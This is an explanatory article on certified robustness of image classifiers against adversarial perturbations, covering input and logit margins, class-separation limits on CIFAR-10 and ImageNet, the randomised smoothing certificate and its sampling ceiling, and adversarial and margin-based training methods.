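# Training decision boundaries for certified adversarial robustness at large perturbation radii

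## What is a certified radius, and when is it large?

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the picture, often too slight for a person to see, chosen to make the classifier switch to another class. Certified robustness is the branch of machine learning that develops proofs that a prediction withstands such changes. For a given picture, the proof gives a certified radius, and no perturbation smaller than this radius can change the prediction. Ordinary training tends to leave the radius tiny, so researchers have developed training methods that move the decision boundary, the set of points where the prediction changes, further from the data.

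*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the subject to two groups that found the weakness independently, in papers from 2013 and 2014. It reports that many defences followed, and that those without proofs tended to hold against existing attacks but weaken once someone wrote a stronger attack or tuned an old one better. A proof covers every perturbation of the stated size, including those that no existing attack would find.

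### Two margins

An image classifier receives each picture as a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, the standard small benchmark, has 50,000 training and 10,000 test pictures in ten classes. Each picture is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers, which researchers usually scale to between 0 and 1. A perturbation δ is a list of the same length that is added to the picture. Its ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length, √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²), where d is the number of input values, and its ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single value. Changing only one value by 0.5 makes both norms 0.5, while changing all 3,072 values by 0.01 gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.01 and an ℓ2 norm of about 0.55.

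The network gives every class a score, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest score. *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two quantities called margins. The logit margin φ(x), measured at the network's output, is the true class's score minus the highest other score. The input margin is the distance from x to the nearest point on the decision boundary, which is the set of inputs where the two highest scores are equal.

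A classifier with two inputs and two classes shows how much the logit margin and the input margin can differ. Suppose its logit margin is φ(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2, which at the point (1, 1) equals 3 + 4 − 2 = 5. The input margin is the distance from that point to the boundary line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 2. This distance is the logit margin divided by the length of the weight vector (3, 4), or 5/5 = 1, and the nearest boundary point is (0.4, 0.2). Multiplying the weights and the bias by ten raises both the logit margin and the weight vector's length to 50, but the line doesn't move and the input margin is still 1.

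Real networks can therefore easily raise their logit margins by scaling up their scores, without becoming any harder to fool. Brau and colleagues plot the scores of two networks around one CIFAR-10 picture. The first is an ordinary ResNet-56, a common convolutional network, whose logit margin of 10.2 vanishes within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. The second has a built-in limit on how fast its scores can change, and its certified radius at the same picture is about 0.24. This is only one picture, but the linear example already shows that we can't judge robustness from the logit margin without knowing how quickly it can shrink.

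### Attacks and certificates

Nobody has a formula for the input margin of a deep network like the one for the line, but we can bound it from both sides. An attack searches for a nearby input with a different prediction. If it finds one at distance 0.9, the input margin is at most 0.9, and a better attack might find a closer one. A certificate is a proof that the prediction doesn't change within some radius. If that radius is 0.4, the input margin is at least 0.4. The input margin is the largest radius that any correct proof could certify.

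When an attack finds nothing, the boundary may still be close, and when a method certifies only a small radius, the classifier may be robust to larger perturbations than the method can prove. Deciding exactly whether a network can be fooled within a given distance would remove this uncertainty, but the problem is NP-complete for the usual feed-forward networks built on ReLU units, which pass positive values and set negative ones to zero. Brau and colleagues conclude that this rules out exact verification in real time for a network of any interesting size, and most practical certificates run faster by proving a radius that may be smaller than the true one.

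Three sources of certificates dominate the literature on large radii:

- Randomised smoothing takes a majority vote of a network's predictions over many noisy copies of the picture, and the size of the majority gives an ℓ2 radius that holds with a stated probability.
- A Lipschitz constant K limits how far the scores can move per unit of change in the input, which Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, write as ‖f(u) − f(v)‖₂ ≤ K‖u − v‖₂, and with a known K one can turn a logit margin into a radius.
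- Interval bounds start from the range that each input value can take under the perturbation and carry those ranges through the layers, to check whether any other class could overtake the predicted one.

None of these certificates shows that the prediction is correct. A network that confidently misclassifies a picture of a cat as a dog may have a large certified radius at that picture, which guarantees that it will classify every input within that radius as a dog too. Certifying correctness would require the true label at the time of use, but that label is what the classifier is meant to predict.

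The field's main measure is certified accuracy at radius r, the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Suppose a test set has four pictures, and the classifier labels three correctly, with certified radii of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.2, and the fourth incorrectly, with a radius of 2. Clean accuracy, measured on unperturbed pictures, is 75%. Certified accuracy is 50% at r = 0.25 and 25% at r = 1, and the fourth picture never counts because its label is wrong. Some papers also report the average certified radius (ACR), which counts a misclassified picture's radius as zero. Since each certified radius is a lower bound, certified accuracy understates the share of pictures on which the classifier is both correct and stable, whereas accuracy under attack overstates it.

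### The scale of radii

Papers on Lipschitz-bounded networks usually report ℓ2 radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42. Ordinary image files have 256 brightness levels, so 1/255 is a change of one level. Papers on randomised smoothing tend to start at 0.25 and go up to 2, sometimes beyond, so the two sets of radii overlap only at the bottom of the smoothing range.

An attacker can concentrate an ℓ2 perturbation in a few pixels or spread it across the whole image. A perturbation of length r spread evenly over d values changes each value by r/√d. For an image with 3,072 values, √d is about 55.4. Images from ImageNet, the standard large benchmark, are usually cropped to 224 by 224 pixels, which gives 150,528 values and a √d of about 388.

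| ℓ2 radius | Even change per value, CIFAR-10 | Even change per value, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 36/255 (0.14) | 0.65 levels | 0.09 levels |
| 108/255 (0.42) | 1.95 levels | 0.28 levels |
| 0.5 | 2.3 levels | 0.33 levels |
| 1 | 4.6 levels | 0.66 levels |
| 2 | 9.2 levels | 1.3 levels |

A certificate in one norm also gives a certificate in the other, because any perturbation δ of an input with d values satisfies ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞. The usual ℓ∞ budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255. Changing all 3,072 values by that amount gives an ℓ2 length of √3,072 × 8/255 = 55.4 × 8/255 = 1.74, so an ℓ2 certificate needs a radius of 1.74 to cover every perturbation within the budget. An ℓ2 certificate of 1 covers ℓ∞ changes only up to 1/55.4, or about 4.6/255. In the other direction, an ℓ∞ certificate of 8/255 by itself guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 8/255, about 0.03, because an ℓ2 attacker may put the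 whole change into a single value.

There is no official threshold for a "large" radius. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 radius of 1 is more than twice the largest radius usually used to evaluate Lipschitz methods, but it still falls well short of covering the customary ℓ∞ budget. On ImageNet, an ℓ2 change of 1 spread evenly across the image alters each pixel value by less than one brightness level.

### Do the data leave room?

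If two images from different classes are a distance D apart, no classifier can be correct on both and have a radius above D/2 at both, because the two neighbourhoods would overlap and any shared point can have only one prediction. If such images were close together, no training method could achieve correct predictions with large radii on both.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured these distances in the ℓ∞ norm on four datasets. For every training image, they found the nearest training image with a different label. On CIFAR-10, the smallest such distance was 0.212 between training images and 0.220 between test and training images. Half of 0.212 is 0.106, or about 27/255, which is more than three times the usual perturbation budget. On Restricted ImageNet, a nine-class subset that they shrank to 64 by 64 pixels, the minimum was 0.180,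 compared with a budget of 0.005.

They then proved that this kind of separation is enough for a perfect classifier to exist. If pictures of different classes are always at least 2r apart, the classifier can predict the class whose nearest member is closest to the input. A picture from class y is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. When the picture is moved by less than r, its distance to class y stays below r and its distance to every other class stays above r, so the prediction doesn't change. The classifier is therefore correct on every picture, with an input margin of at least r.

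However, building this classifier requires knowing every picture that each class could contain. Yang and colleagues say that their measurements concern finite datasets and do not imply perfect accuracy on the underlying distribution. They also excluded a handful of pictures, including three in Restricted ImageNet that appear twice, once labelled cat and once labelled dog. With those left in, the minimum separation would be zero.

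When they shuffled the CIFAR-10 labels at random, the minimum distance between differently labelled training images fell from 0.212 to 0.125, but the mean distance from an image to its nearest differently labelled neighbour barely changed, from 0.479 to 0.476. The typical gap therefore seems to reflect how sparsely 50,000 images fill a 3,072-dimensional space, and to have little to do with the classes themselves. This result is, if anything, more discouraging than they suggest, because the gap leaves room for a boundary but gives little help in finding one that also works on new images.

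Their training results fit that reading. A network they trained on attacked pictures withstood the attack on about 93% of CIFAR-10's training pictures and 43.5% of its test pictures, at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031. When they also trained a network on the test set, only to see whether it could represent such a function, it reached 99.99% under attack. These figures measure empirical robustness, which is not proven, but they suggest that the difficulty is in generalising from the training set.

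*Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) gives a less hopeful estimate, based on Bayes error, the error that even the best possible classifier makes because some inputs could reasonably carry either label. Requiring robustness to perturbations raises this minimum error, since a clear picture may lie within the perturbation radius of ambiguous ones. For FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, the paper estimates ordinary Bayes error at 3.1% to 5.2%, and the error that no certified classifier could avoid at 25.0% to 32.7%. The CIFAR-10 figure is for an ℓ∞ budget of only 2/255. If that figure is right, certified accuracy there cannot exceed 75%.

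The two papers differ in how they treat the space between pictures. Yang and colleagues give each picture one certain label and treat the space around it as free to assign. In the Bayes-error argument, that space contains possible pictures with uncertain labels. Nobody can directly observe those label probabilities for photographs, so the ceiling is only as accurate as the estimate of them. It therefore seems safer to treat the ceiling as a warning than as a limit.

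Most large-radius work uses the ℓ2 norm, which leaves less room between classes. Park, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Feature Alignment*, found a minimum ℓ2 distance of 2.83 between CIFAR-10 training pictures of different classes. The two pictures in the closest pair therefore can't both be correctly certified at a radius above half that distance, or 1.42. All the usual Lipschitz radii are well below this limit, as is a radius of 1, but a radius of 2 exceeds it, and so does the 1.74 needed to cover the customary ℓ∞ budget. The limit may affect few pictures, because the minimum distance averaged over pairs of classes is 5.06. On CIFAR-100, a related dataset with a hundred classes, the minimum distance is zero.

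Park and colleagues also tried the simplest distance-based classifier, which gives a test picture the label of its nearest training picture. Using ℓ2 distance, it classified only 35% of CIFAR-10's test set correctly. They conclude that a conflict between accuracy and robustness is inherent in pixel space. That conclusion is too strong, because the failure of one crude rule on a finite sample does not contradict a proof that some good classifier exists. The result does show that a test picture can lie nearer to the wrong class than to its own even when the gap between classes is wide.

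A minimum distance doesn't show how many pictures are in conflict. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, calculated this for pairs of classes, with 2,000 training pictures from each. They counted two pictures of different classes as conflicting when their distance was at most twice the ℓ2 budget, then matched conflicting pictures into as many separate pairs as possible. Any classifier under attack makes at least one error on each pair, so the number of pairs gives the lowest error that any classifier could achieve on those pictures. Forcing a classifier down to guessing took a much larger budget for cats against horses in CIFAR-10 than for two datasets of simpler pictures. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, later extended the idea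 to many classes, but this took so much computation that they had to use upper and lower bounds on the optimum instead.

In the cats-and-horses experiment, a ResNet-18 that was 97% accurate on clean pictures fell short of the theoretical optimum under attack. The more telling result is that its adversarial training failed to converge at ℓ2 budgets above just 1.5.

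## How does randomised smoothing certify a prediction, and what limits its radius?

Nobody can compute the distance from a picture to the decision boundary of a large network. Randomised smoothing avoids the problem by using the network to build a different classifier, for which this distance is easier to bound from below. The network, now called the base classifier f, labels many noisy copies of the picture x. Each copy is x + ε, where the entries of ε are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier g predicts the class c with the largest p_c(x), the probability that f assigns class c to x + ε.

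Perturbing the image shifts the whole distribution of noisy copies by the same amount. The old and new distributions overlap, which limits how much a small shift can change the vote shares, however erratic the network is. The certificate quantifies this limit.

### The theorem

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the guarantee that most later work uses. Let p_A be the probability of the most likely class at x and p_B that of the runner-up. Then g gives the same prediction at x + δ for every perturbation δ with an ℓ2 norm below

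R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ(a) is the probability that a number drawn from a standard Gaussian falls below a, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.841) = 1 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) = 2. The formula still gives a valid radius when a lower bound replaces p_A and an upper bound replaces p_B.

The proof relies on Φ⁻¹(p_c(x)) having a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ for each class c. This can be shown by comparing the Gaussian centred at x with the one centred at x + δ, for a fixed perturbation δ. The ratio of their densities at a point z depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ. If the region that f assigns to class c has probability p under the first Gaussian, the worst case is the region with the least probability under the second. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, from statistical testing, that region contains every point whose position along δ is below some threshold, so its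 boundary is flat and perpendicular to δ.

That boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p) from x, measured along δ, and so σΦ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂ from x + δ. The region's probability under the second cloud is therefore Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ). This means that Φ⁻¹ of the region's probability falls by exactly ‖δ‖₂/σ. For any other region, it can fall by at most this amount and, by symmetry, rise by at most this amount.

After a perturbation δ, Φ⁻¹ of the top class's probability is at least Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ, and Φ⁻¹ of any other class's probability is at most Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖₂/σ. The first bound exceeds the second whenever ‖δ‖₂ < R, so the top class stays the most probable, which proves the theorem.

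The other classes together have probability 1 − p_A, so 1 − p_A is always a valid upper bound on p_B. With this bound, the radius simplifies to σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which is positive only if p_A is above one half. The simplified radius is smaller than the full formula's when several classes share the remaining probability. With p_A = 0.7 and p_B = 0.1, the full formula gives 0.90σ and the simplified one gives 0.52σ. Cohen and colleagues used the simplified formula because they found that the remaining probability usually goes to a single runner-up class.

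### How tight is it?

Cohen and colleagues proved that R is the largest radius that can be certified from p_A and p_B alone. For every perturbation longer than R, some base classifier with exactly those probabilities has a smoothed prediction that changes.

For a linear classifier with two classes, the certificate is exact, meaning that R equals the input margin. Smoothing leaves such a classifier's predictions unchanged, because most noisy copies of a picture fall on the same side of a flat boundary as the picture itself. In the earlier example, the boundary is 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 2 and the point (1, 1) has an input margin of 1. At σ = 0.5 the boundary is two standard deviations away, so p_A = Φ(2) = 0.977 and R = 0.5 × 2 = 1. At σ = 1 it is one standard deviation away, so p_A falls to 0.841 and R is again 1.

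When the boundary is curved or broken, the certified radius can be far smaller than the true one. Cohen and colleagues construct a one-dimensional case in which the base classifier predicts class B inside a short interval and class A everywhere else. With σ = 1 and an interval from −0.61 to 0.61, class A receives 54% of the votes at the centre, for a certified radius of 0.1. Class B's vote share is highest at the centre, so the smoothed classifier predicts A everywhere and its true radius is infinite. The certificate is small because a flat boundary 0.1 away would give the same vote shares at that point.

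### Certifying one picture

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so it has to come from sampling. The standard procedure has four steps:

1. Run the base classifier on a small number of noisy copies, typically 100, and take the most frequent class as the candidate.
2. Draw a fresh and much larger set of noisy copies, typically 100,000, and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Turn the count into a lower bound on p_A that is correct with probability at least 99.9%, using the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard interval for proportions.
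4. If the bound is at or below one half, abstain. Otherwise return the candidate and the radius σΦ⁻¹(lower bound).

The second sample has to be fresh because a class chosen for appearing most often in one sample will tend to look more probable there than it is.

Suppose σ = 0.5 and the candidate receives 99,000 of 100,000 votes. The lower bound is then about 0.989, and Φ⁻¹(0.989) is about 2.29, so the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.29, or about 1.15. Without the allowance for sampling error, the radius would be about 1.16, so the allowance barely reduces it at this vote share.

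Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so published certified accuracies are approximate. Cohen and colleagues give a correction that produces a lower bound on the true certified accuracy over a whole test set. It lowers a certified accuracy of 49% on 500 pictures to about 48%, at 99.9% confidence. On 10,000 pictures, it subtracts only about a quarter of a percentage point.

Computing time is a bigger problem. On an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, certification took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 picture and 110 seconds per ImageNet picture. Certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures at that speed would take two months; Cohen and colleagues certified every hundredth one. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) still gives the usual requirement as 10,000 to 100,000 passes through the network per picture,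 although some schemes need less computation.

Predicting a class without certifying a radius needs far fewer votes. With 100 votes per ImageNet picture at σ = 0.25, prediction took 0.15 seconds, and the program was right on 65% of pictures and abstained on 12%. With 10,000 votes, it abstained on only 1%. The theorem covers only the ideal vote over infinitely many noisy copies. An attacker who stays just inside the certified radius can bring the top class down to barely half the votes, and a program with a finite sample will then often abstain.

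The vote must also count every noisy copy. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) examines systems that discard some copies before the vote, such as those on which the network is unsure. If a system discards nine in ten copies and 90% of the rest agree on a class, that class has only 9% of all the copies, and the theorem applies to the 9%. In one of the paper's examples, with σ = 1, the class's share of the remaining votes is 0.576. The standard formula then gives a radius of 0.19, although the decision boundary is only 0.10 away. Putting each class's share of all the copies into the two-class formula gives exactly 0.10.

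### The sampling ceiling

If all n votes agree, the best lower bound on p_A at 99.9% confidence is 0.001^(1/n). For 100,000 votes, this bound is 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.81σ. This is the largest radius that can be certified for any image with that many votes, even if the base classifier gives the same answer everywhere.

| Unanimous votes | Lower bound on p_A | Largest radius | At σ = 0.5 |
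|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.81σ | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999993 | 4.35σ | 2.17 |

Each tenfold increase in computing raises the maximum certified radius by less than the one before. Brau and colleagues list the probabilistic guarantee and the computing required as the two drawbacks of smoothing, and note that higher confidence requires more computing. But with 100,000 votes, cutting the allowed error from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the maximum radius only from 3.81σ to 3.64σ.

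A radius of 2 therefore cannot be certified at σ = 0.5 with the usual 100,000 votes, since it would take about 218,000 unanimous ones. At σ = 1 the same radius needs only p_A = Φ(2) = 0.977, which takes roughly 97,900 votes out of 100,000. This is the main reason to use more noise for larger radii, but the base classifier must then recognise much noisier pictures.

### The Gaussian-noise baseline

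The theorem holds for any base classifier, but one trained only on clean images gives almost useless certificates. A noise vector typically has length σ√d, which at σ = 0.5 is about 28 on CIFAR-10 and 194 on ImageNet, so the noisy copies are far from anything in an ordinary training set. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, smoothed networks trained without noise. At σ = 0.25, at least three quarters of the CIFAR-10 classes had zero accuracy, and the median class accuracy on ImageNet fell from 78% to 10%.

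A simple remedy is to add Gaussian noise to every training picture, at the same σ that the smoothed classifier will use, and otherwise train as usual. The usual training loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. Cohen and colleagues argue that training should ideally maximise the log-probability that the network labels a noisy copy correctly, but this quantity has no useful gradient because it depends only on which class scores highest. Replacing that choice with the network's smooth class probabilities gives an approximate objective, and lowering the average cross-entropy on noisy copies raises a lower bound on it. In their tests at σ = 0.5, training with a different noise level reduced certified accuracy, and too little noise seemed to do more harm than too much.

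The results below are the field's historical reference point, and later training objectives improve on them. The base classifier for CIFAR-10 was a 110-layer residual network, and certification used the full test set. All figures are percentages, and the radius-0 column shows clean accuracy.

| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.12 | 83 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
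| σ = 0.25 | 77 | 61 | 42 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 0.50 | 66 | 55 | 43 | 32 | 22 | 14 | 8 |
| σ = 1.00 | 47 | 41 | 34 | 28 | 22 | 17 | 14 |

For ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues tested another residual network, ResNet-50, on the sample of 500 pictures. With so few pictures, differences of two or three points may be due to chance.

| ImageNet | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
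| σ = 0.25 | 67 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 0.50 | 57 | 46 | 37 | 29 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 1.00 | 44 | 38 | 33 | 26 | 19 | 15 | 12 |

The zeros occur because the finite number of samples limits the certified radius. At σ = 0.25, for example, the limit is 0.95, so no image can have a certified radius of 1.

On CIFAR-10, smoothing with the large network certified more images at every radius than the strongest rival method Cohen and colleagues tested, though the rival's guarantees were deterministic. Still, the best certified accuracy was 22% at radius 1 and 14% at radius 1.5. The distances between classes rule out very few correct certificates at these radii, so most of the shortfall must have another cause.

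### What more noise costs

Raising the noise level σ from 0.12 to 1 on CIFAR-10 lowers clean accuracy from 83% to 47%. At radius 1, σ = 0.5 and σ = 1 each certify 22% of images, but σ = 0.5 has a clean accuracy of 66%. The larger σ certifies more images only beyond that radius.

Mohapatra and colleagues measured the same trade-off over a wider range of noise and broke it down by class. They trained every base classifier on noise of the same σ.

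| σ | Accuracy on weakest class | Accuracy on strongest class | ACR | Mean radius of correct pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 68% | 93% | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| 0.25 | 55% | 89% | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| 0.50 | 42% | 82% | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| 1.00 | 21% | 73% | 0.50 | 1.07 |
| 1.50 | 10% | 61% | 0.44 | 1.25 |
| 2.00 | 5% | 53% | 0.38 | 1.40 |
| 3.00 | 1% | 41% | 0.32 | 1.80 |

As σ rises, the correctly classified pictures gain larger radii but become fewer, so the average certified radius (ACR) peaks between σ = 0.5 and σ = 1. Accuracy also falls unevenly across classes. Cats were among the hardest pictures even at low noise (σ = 0.12), with 67% accuracy against 92% for automobiles. At σ = 1 the gap was wider, with 22% for cats against 68% for ships.

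Mohapatra and colleagues trace this to the geometry of the decision regions, the sets of inputs that the classifier assigns to each class. A flat boundary stays where it is under smoothing, because half the noise around any boundary point lands on each side. Where a region bulges outwards, more than half the noise around its edge lands outside, so the boundary moves inwards. They prove that, with two classes, any unbounded region that fits inside a half-space without filling it shrinks this way once σ is large enough.

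The extreme case is a class whose region is a ball of radius ρ. When σ√d, the typical length of the noise, is well above ρ, most noisy copies of even the ball's centre fall outside the ball. The region disappears when σ exceeds ρ√(k/d), where k is the number of classes. For a ball of radius 1 and two classes, the region disappeared at σ = 0.651 in three dimensions and at σ = 0.141 in fifty.

The same bound applies to real pictures. With input values between 0 and 1, every possible picture lies in a ball of radius √d/2 around uniform mid-grey. A certificate compares one class with all the others together, so k = 2, and the bound becomes (√d/2) × √(2/d) ≈ 0.707 for any number of dimensions d. If a class's region lies wholly inside this ball, none of its pictures can be certified at σ = 0.708 or above.

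The baseline does certify pictures at σ = 1, so the regions of those classes must extend beyond the ball. Training on noise probably extends them, since it makes the network label points far outside the range of real pictures. Mohapatra and colleagues agree that noise training offsets some of the shrinkage, but they argue that it doesn't cancel all of it and can let some classes expand into the regions of others.

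They also tried averaging the training loss over multiple noisy copies of each picture. At σ = 0.5, increasing the number of copies from one to 25 raised accuracy on the weakest class from 46% to 52%, but using 50 copies reduced it to 0%. They take this collapse as a sign of a more fundamental problem with noise training, but it could also be a failed training run. The steady widening of the gap up to σ = 1 is better evidence for their case.

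### Norms above ℓ2

The formula for R doesn't contain the number of input values d, but Cohen and colleagues argue that smoothing can certify a larger ℓ2 radius on larger images because they tolerate more noise. A given radius means a smaller change to each value in a larger image, and the increase in radius can make up for this. If a classifier first averages every 2-by-2 block of pixels, the noise in each average has half the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel. One can therefore double σ, keep the same vote shares and get twice the radius.

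However, doubling the image's height and width also doubles √d, so the certified change per value, spread evenly, stays the same. Keeping that change constant from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet would need a radius seven times as large. In the tables above, 14% certified accuracy at σ = 1 corresponds to a radius of 1.5 on CIFAR-10 and about 2.7 on ImageNet, which is less than double. This comparison is only rough, because the two tasks differ in much more than image size and nobody ran the baseline at σ = 7.

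The loss matters most for perturbations measured in the ℓ∞ norm. On CIFAR-10, covering the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, and the baseline certifies at most 14% of images at that radius. On ImageNet, the same budget requires a radius of 12.2, which is below the sampling ceiling only if σ is at least 3.2.

Changing the shape of the noise can't solve this. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) studied smoothing for general ℓp norms in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*. The ℓp norm of a perturbation δ is (|δ₁|^p + … + |δ_d|^p)^(1/p), which gives ℓ2 when p = 2 and approaches ℓ∞ as p grows. The choice of noise did make a clear difference for the ℓ1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes. At a radius of 4 on ImageNet, smoothing with uniform noise certified 25% of pictures, compared with 14% for the earlier Laplace noise.

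Yang and colleagues proved that, for ℓp norms with p above 2 and large input dimension d, no smoothing scheme can achieve non-trivial certified accuracy beyond a radius of order d^(1/p − 1/2). In the ℓ∞ norm this limit scales as 1/√d, as does the radius obtained by converting an ℓ2 certificate of fixed size to ℓ∞. No choice of noise can improve on that conversion by more than a constant factor, even if the noise varies from one input to another.

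The result applies to certificates that, like the standard one, use only the label probabilities under noise. It does not settle whether using more information about the base classifier would help.

### A second noise distribution

*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) obtains more information about the base classifier by also counting its votes under a second kind of noise. The prediction still uses only the first count. The second count narrows down the possible base classifiers, and the certificate covers the worst one that agrees with both counts.

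The second noise is typically the first truncated to a maximum length. The worst case in the standard proof is a flat decision boundary quite close to the image. In high dimensions, such a boundary would cause errors on shorter noise vectors as well as longer ones. If the base classifier makes no errors on the shorter ones, that rules out the flat boundary and allows a larger radius to be proved.

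Li and colleagues prove this under a "concentration" assumption that the base classifier is always right when the added noise is below a certain length, and that a fixed share of all Gaussian noise is below that length. The first noise must also come from a modified Gaussian distribution that puts more weight near the centre. For sufficiently large d, the method then certifies an ℓ2 radius of at least 0.02σ√d. No ℓ2 radius can grow faster than √d when input values have a fixed range. The corresponding ℓ∞ radius is 0.02σ, which no longer shrinks as d increases.

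The theorem's constant is small, so even if the theorem already held at the dimension of CIFAR-10 images, it would guarantee a radius of only 1.1σ, well below the ordinary sampling ceiling. At ImageNet dimension it would guarantee 7.8σ, about twice that ceiling, but at σ = 0.5 this radius covers ℓ∞ changes of at most 2.6/255. The theorem also assumes the vote probabilities are known exactly, but no finite sample can prove that the base classifier is right on every short noise vector.

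Li and colleagues tested a trained ImageNet network and found that the concentration assumption may hold for a significant portion of images, but not all. With the usual 100,000 votes, their method gave consistently larger radii than the standard certificate on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and MNIST, and the radii kept growing with 200,000 to 800,000 votes.

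## How can training push the nearest decision boundary away from the data?

A certified radius cannot exceed the input margin, so larger certificates need a classifier whose decision boundary lies further from the data. Several training methods attack the network to locate the boundary, then try to move it further away. Researchers evaluate the trained networks by attacking them again, mostly in the ℓ∞ norm on CIFAR-10, so the accuracies below are empirical, and a better attack could lower any of them.

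### One radius for every picture

Adversarial training, the most common defence, trains a network on attacked versions of its training pictures. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, give the objective as

min over θ of the average of max{‖δ‖ ≤ r} loss(f(x + δ; θ), y),

where θ stands for the network's weights and y for the true label of picture x. The inner maximum is the worst loss that an attacker can cause within the radius r. Finding it exactly is NP-hard, so training relies on projected gradient descent (PGD). This attack takes small steps that raise the loss, and pulls the perturbation back inside the radius whenever it leaves. Gowal and colleagues use ten steps of 2/255 each at the usual ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. A popular variant called TRADES keeps the ordinary loss on the clean picture and adds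 a penalty for the largest change in the class probabilities that the attack can cause.

Both methods use the same r for every picture, although the boundary may be 2/255 away from one picture and 20/255 away from another. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) showed in *MMA Training* how this affects the input margin. Suppose a training step lowers the worst loss within r, where the loss is the logit margin with its sign reversed. If r equals the picture's input margin, the step increases that margin. If r is smaller, the step raises a lower bound on the margin. If r is larger, the step raises only an upper bound, and the margin may shrink, because the network is already wrong at distance r and making it less wrong there doesn't stop the boundary from moving closer to the picture.

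Their CIFAR-10 results depend heavily on the choice of r. The figures are percentages, and the last two columns give accuracy under a combination of PGD attacks, some of them made for other networks.

| Training method | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed radius 8/255 | 85 | 46 | 12 |
| Fixed radius 16/255 | 69 | 46 | 23 |
| Fixed radius 24/255 | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Radius rising gradually to 24/255 | 58 | 41 | 24 |
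| TRADES | 85 | 53 | 18 |
| MMA, margins up to 32/255 | 84 | 47 | 19 |

Training at 16/255 nearly doubles the accuracy at that radius but lowers clean accuracy by 16 points. At 24/255 training collapses, and the network does no better than guessing among ten classes. Starting with a small radius and increasing it over the first 50 epochs (passes through the training set) avoids the collapse, as the theory suggests it should.

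Ding and colleagues also tracked the ℓ2 margins of 500 training images. After adversarial training at a fixed ℓ2 radius of 2.5, 37.8% had margins below 0.05, while some others had margins above 2.5. With their own method, MMA, the share below 0.05 was 20.4%. Both shares presumably include misclassified images, whose margin Ding and colleagues define as 0. Even so, the results suggest that a large fixed radius mostly helps images that are already easy.

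### Estimating the margin from the slope

The alternative is to train on the margin itself, which requires some way of measuring it. Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, estimated it by treating the network as linear around each picture. For the true class y and a rival class i, with scores f_y and f_i, the estimated distance to their boundary is

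|f_y(x) − f_i(x)| / ‖∇ₓf_y(x) − ∇ₓf_i(x)‖_q.

Here ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the input, which lists how fast a score changes with each input value. The denominator uses the ℓ2 norm when the perturbation is measured in ℓ2 and the ℓ1 norm when it is measured in ℓ∞. In the earlier example with φ(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2, the point (1, 1) has a logit margin of 5, so its distance to the boundary is 5/5 = 1 in ℓ2 and 5/7 ≈ 0.71 in ℓ∞. The formula gives the exact distances here because φ is linear.

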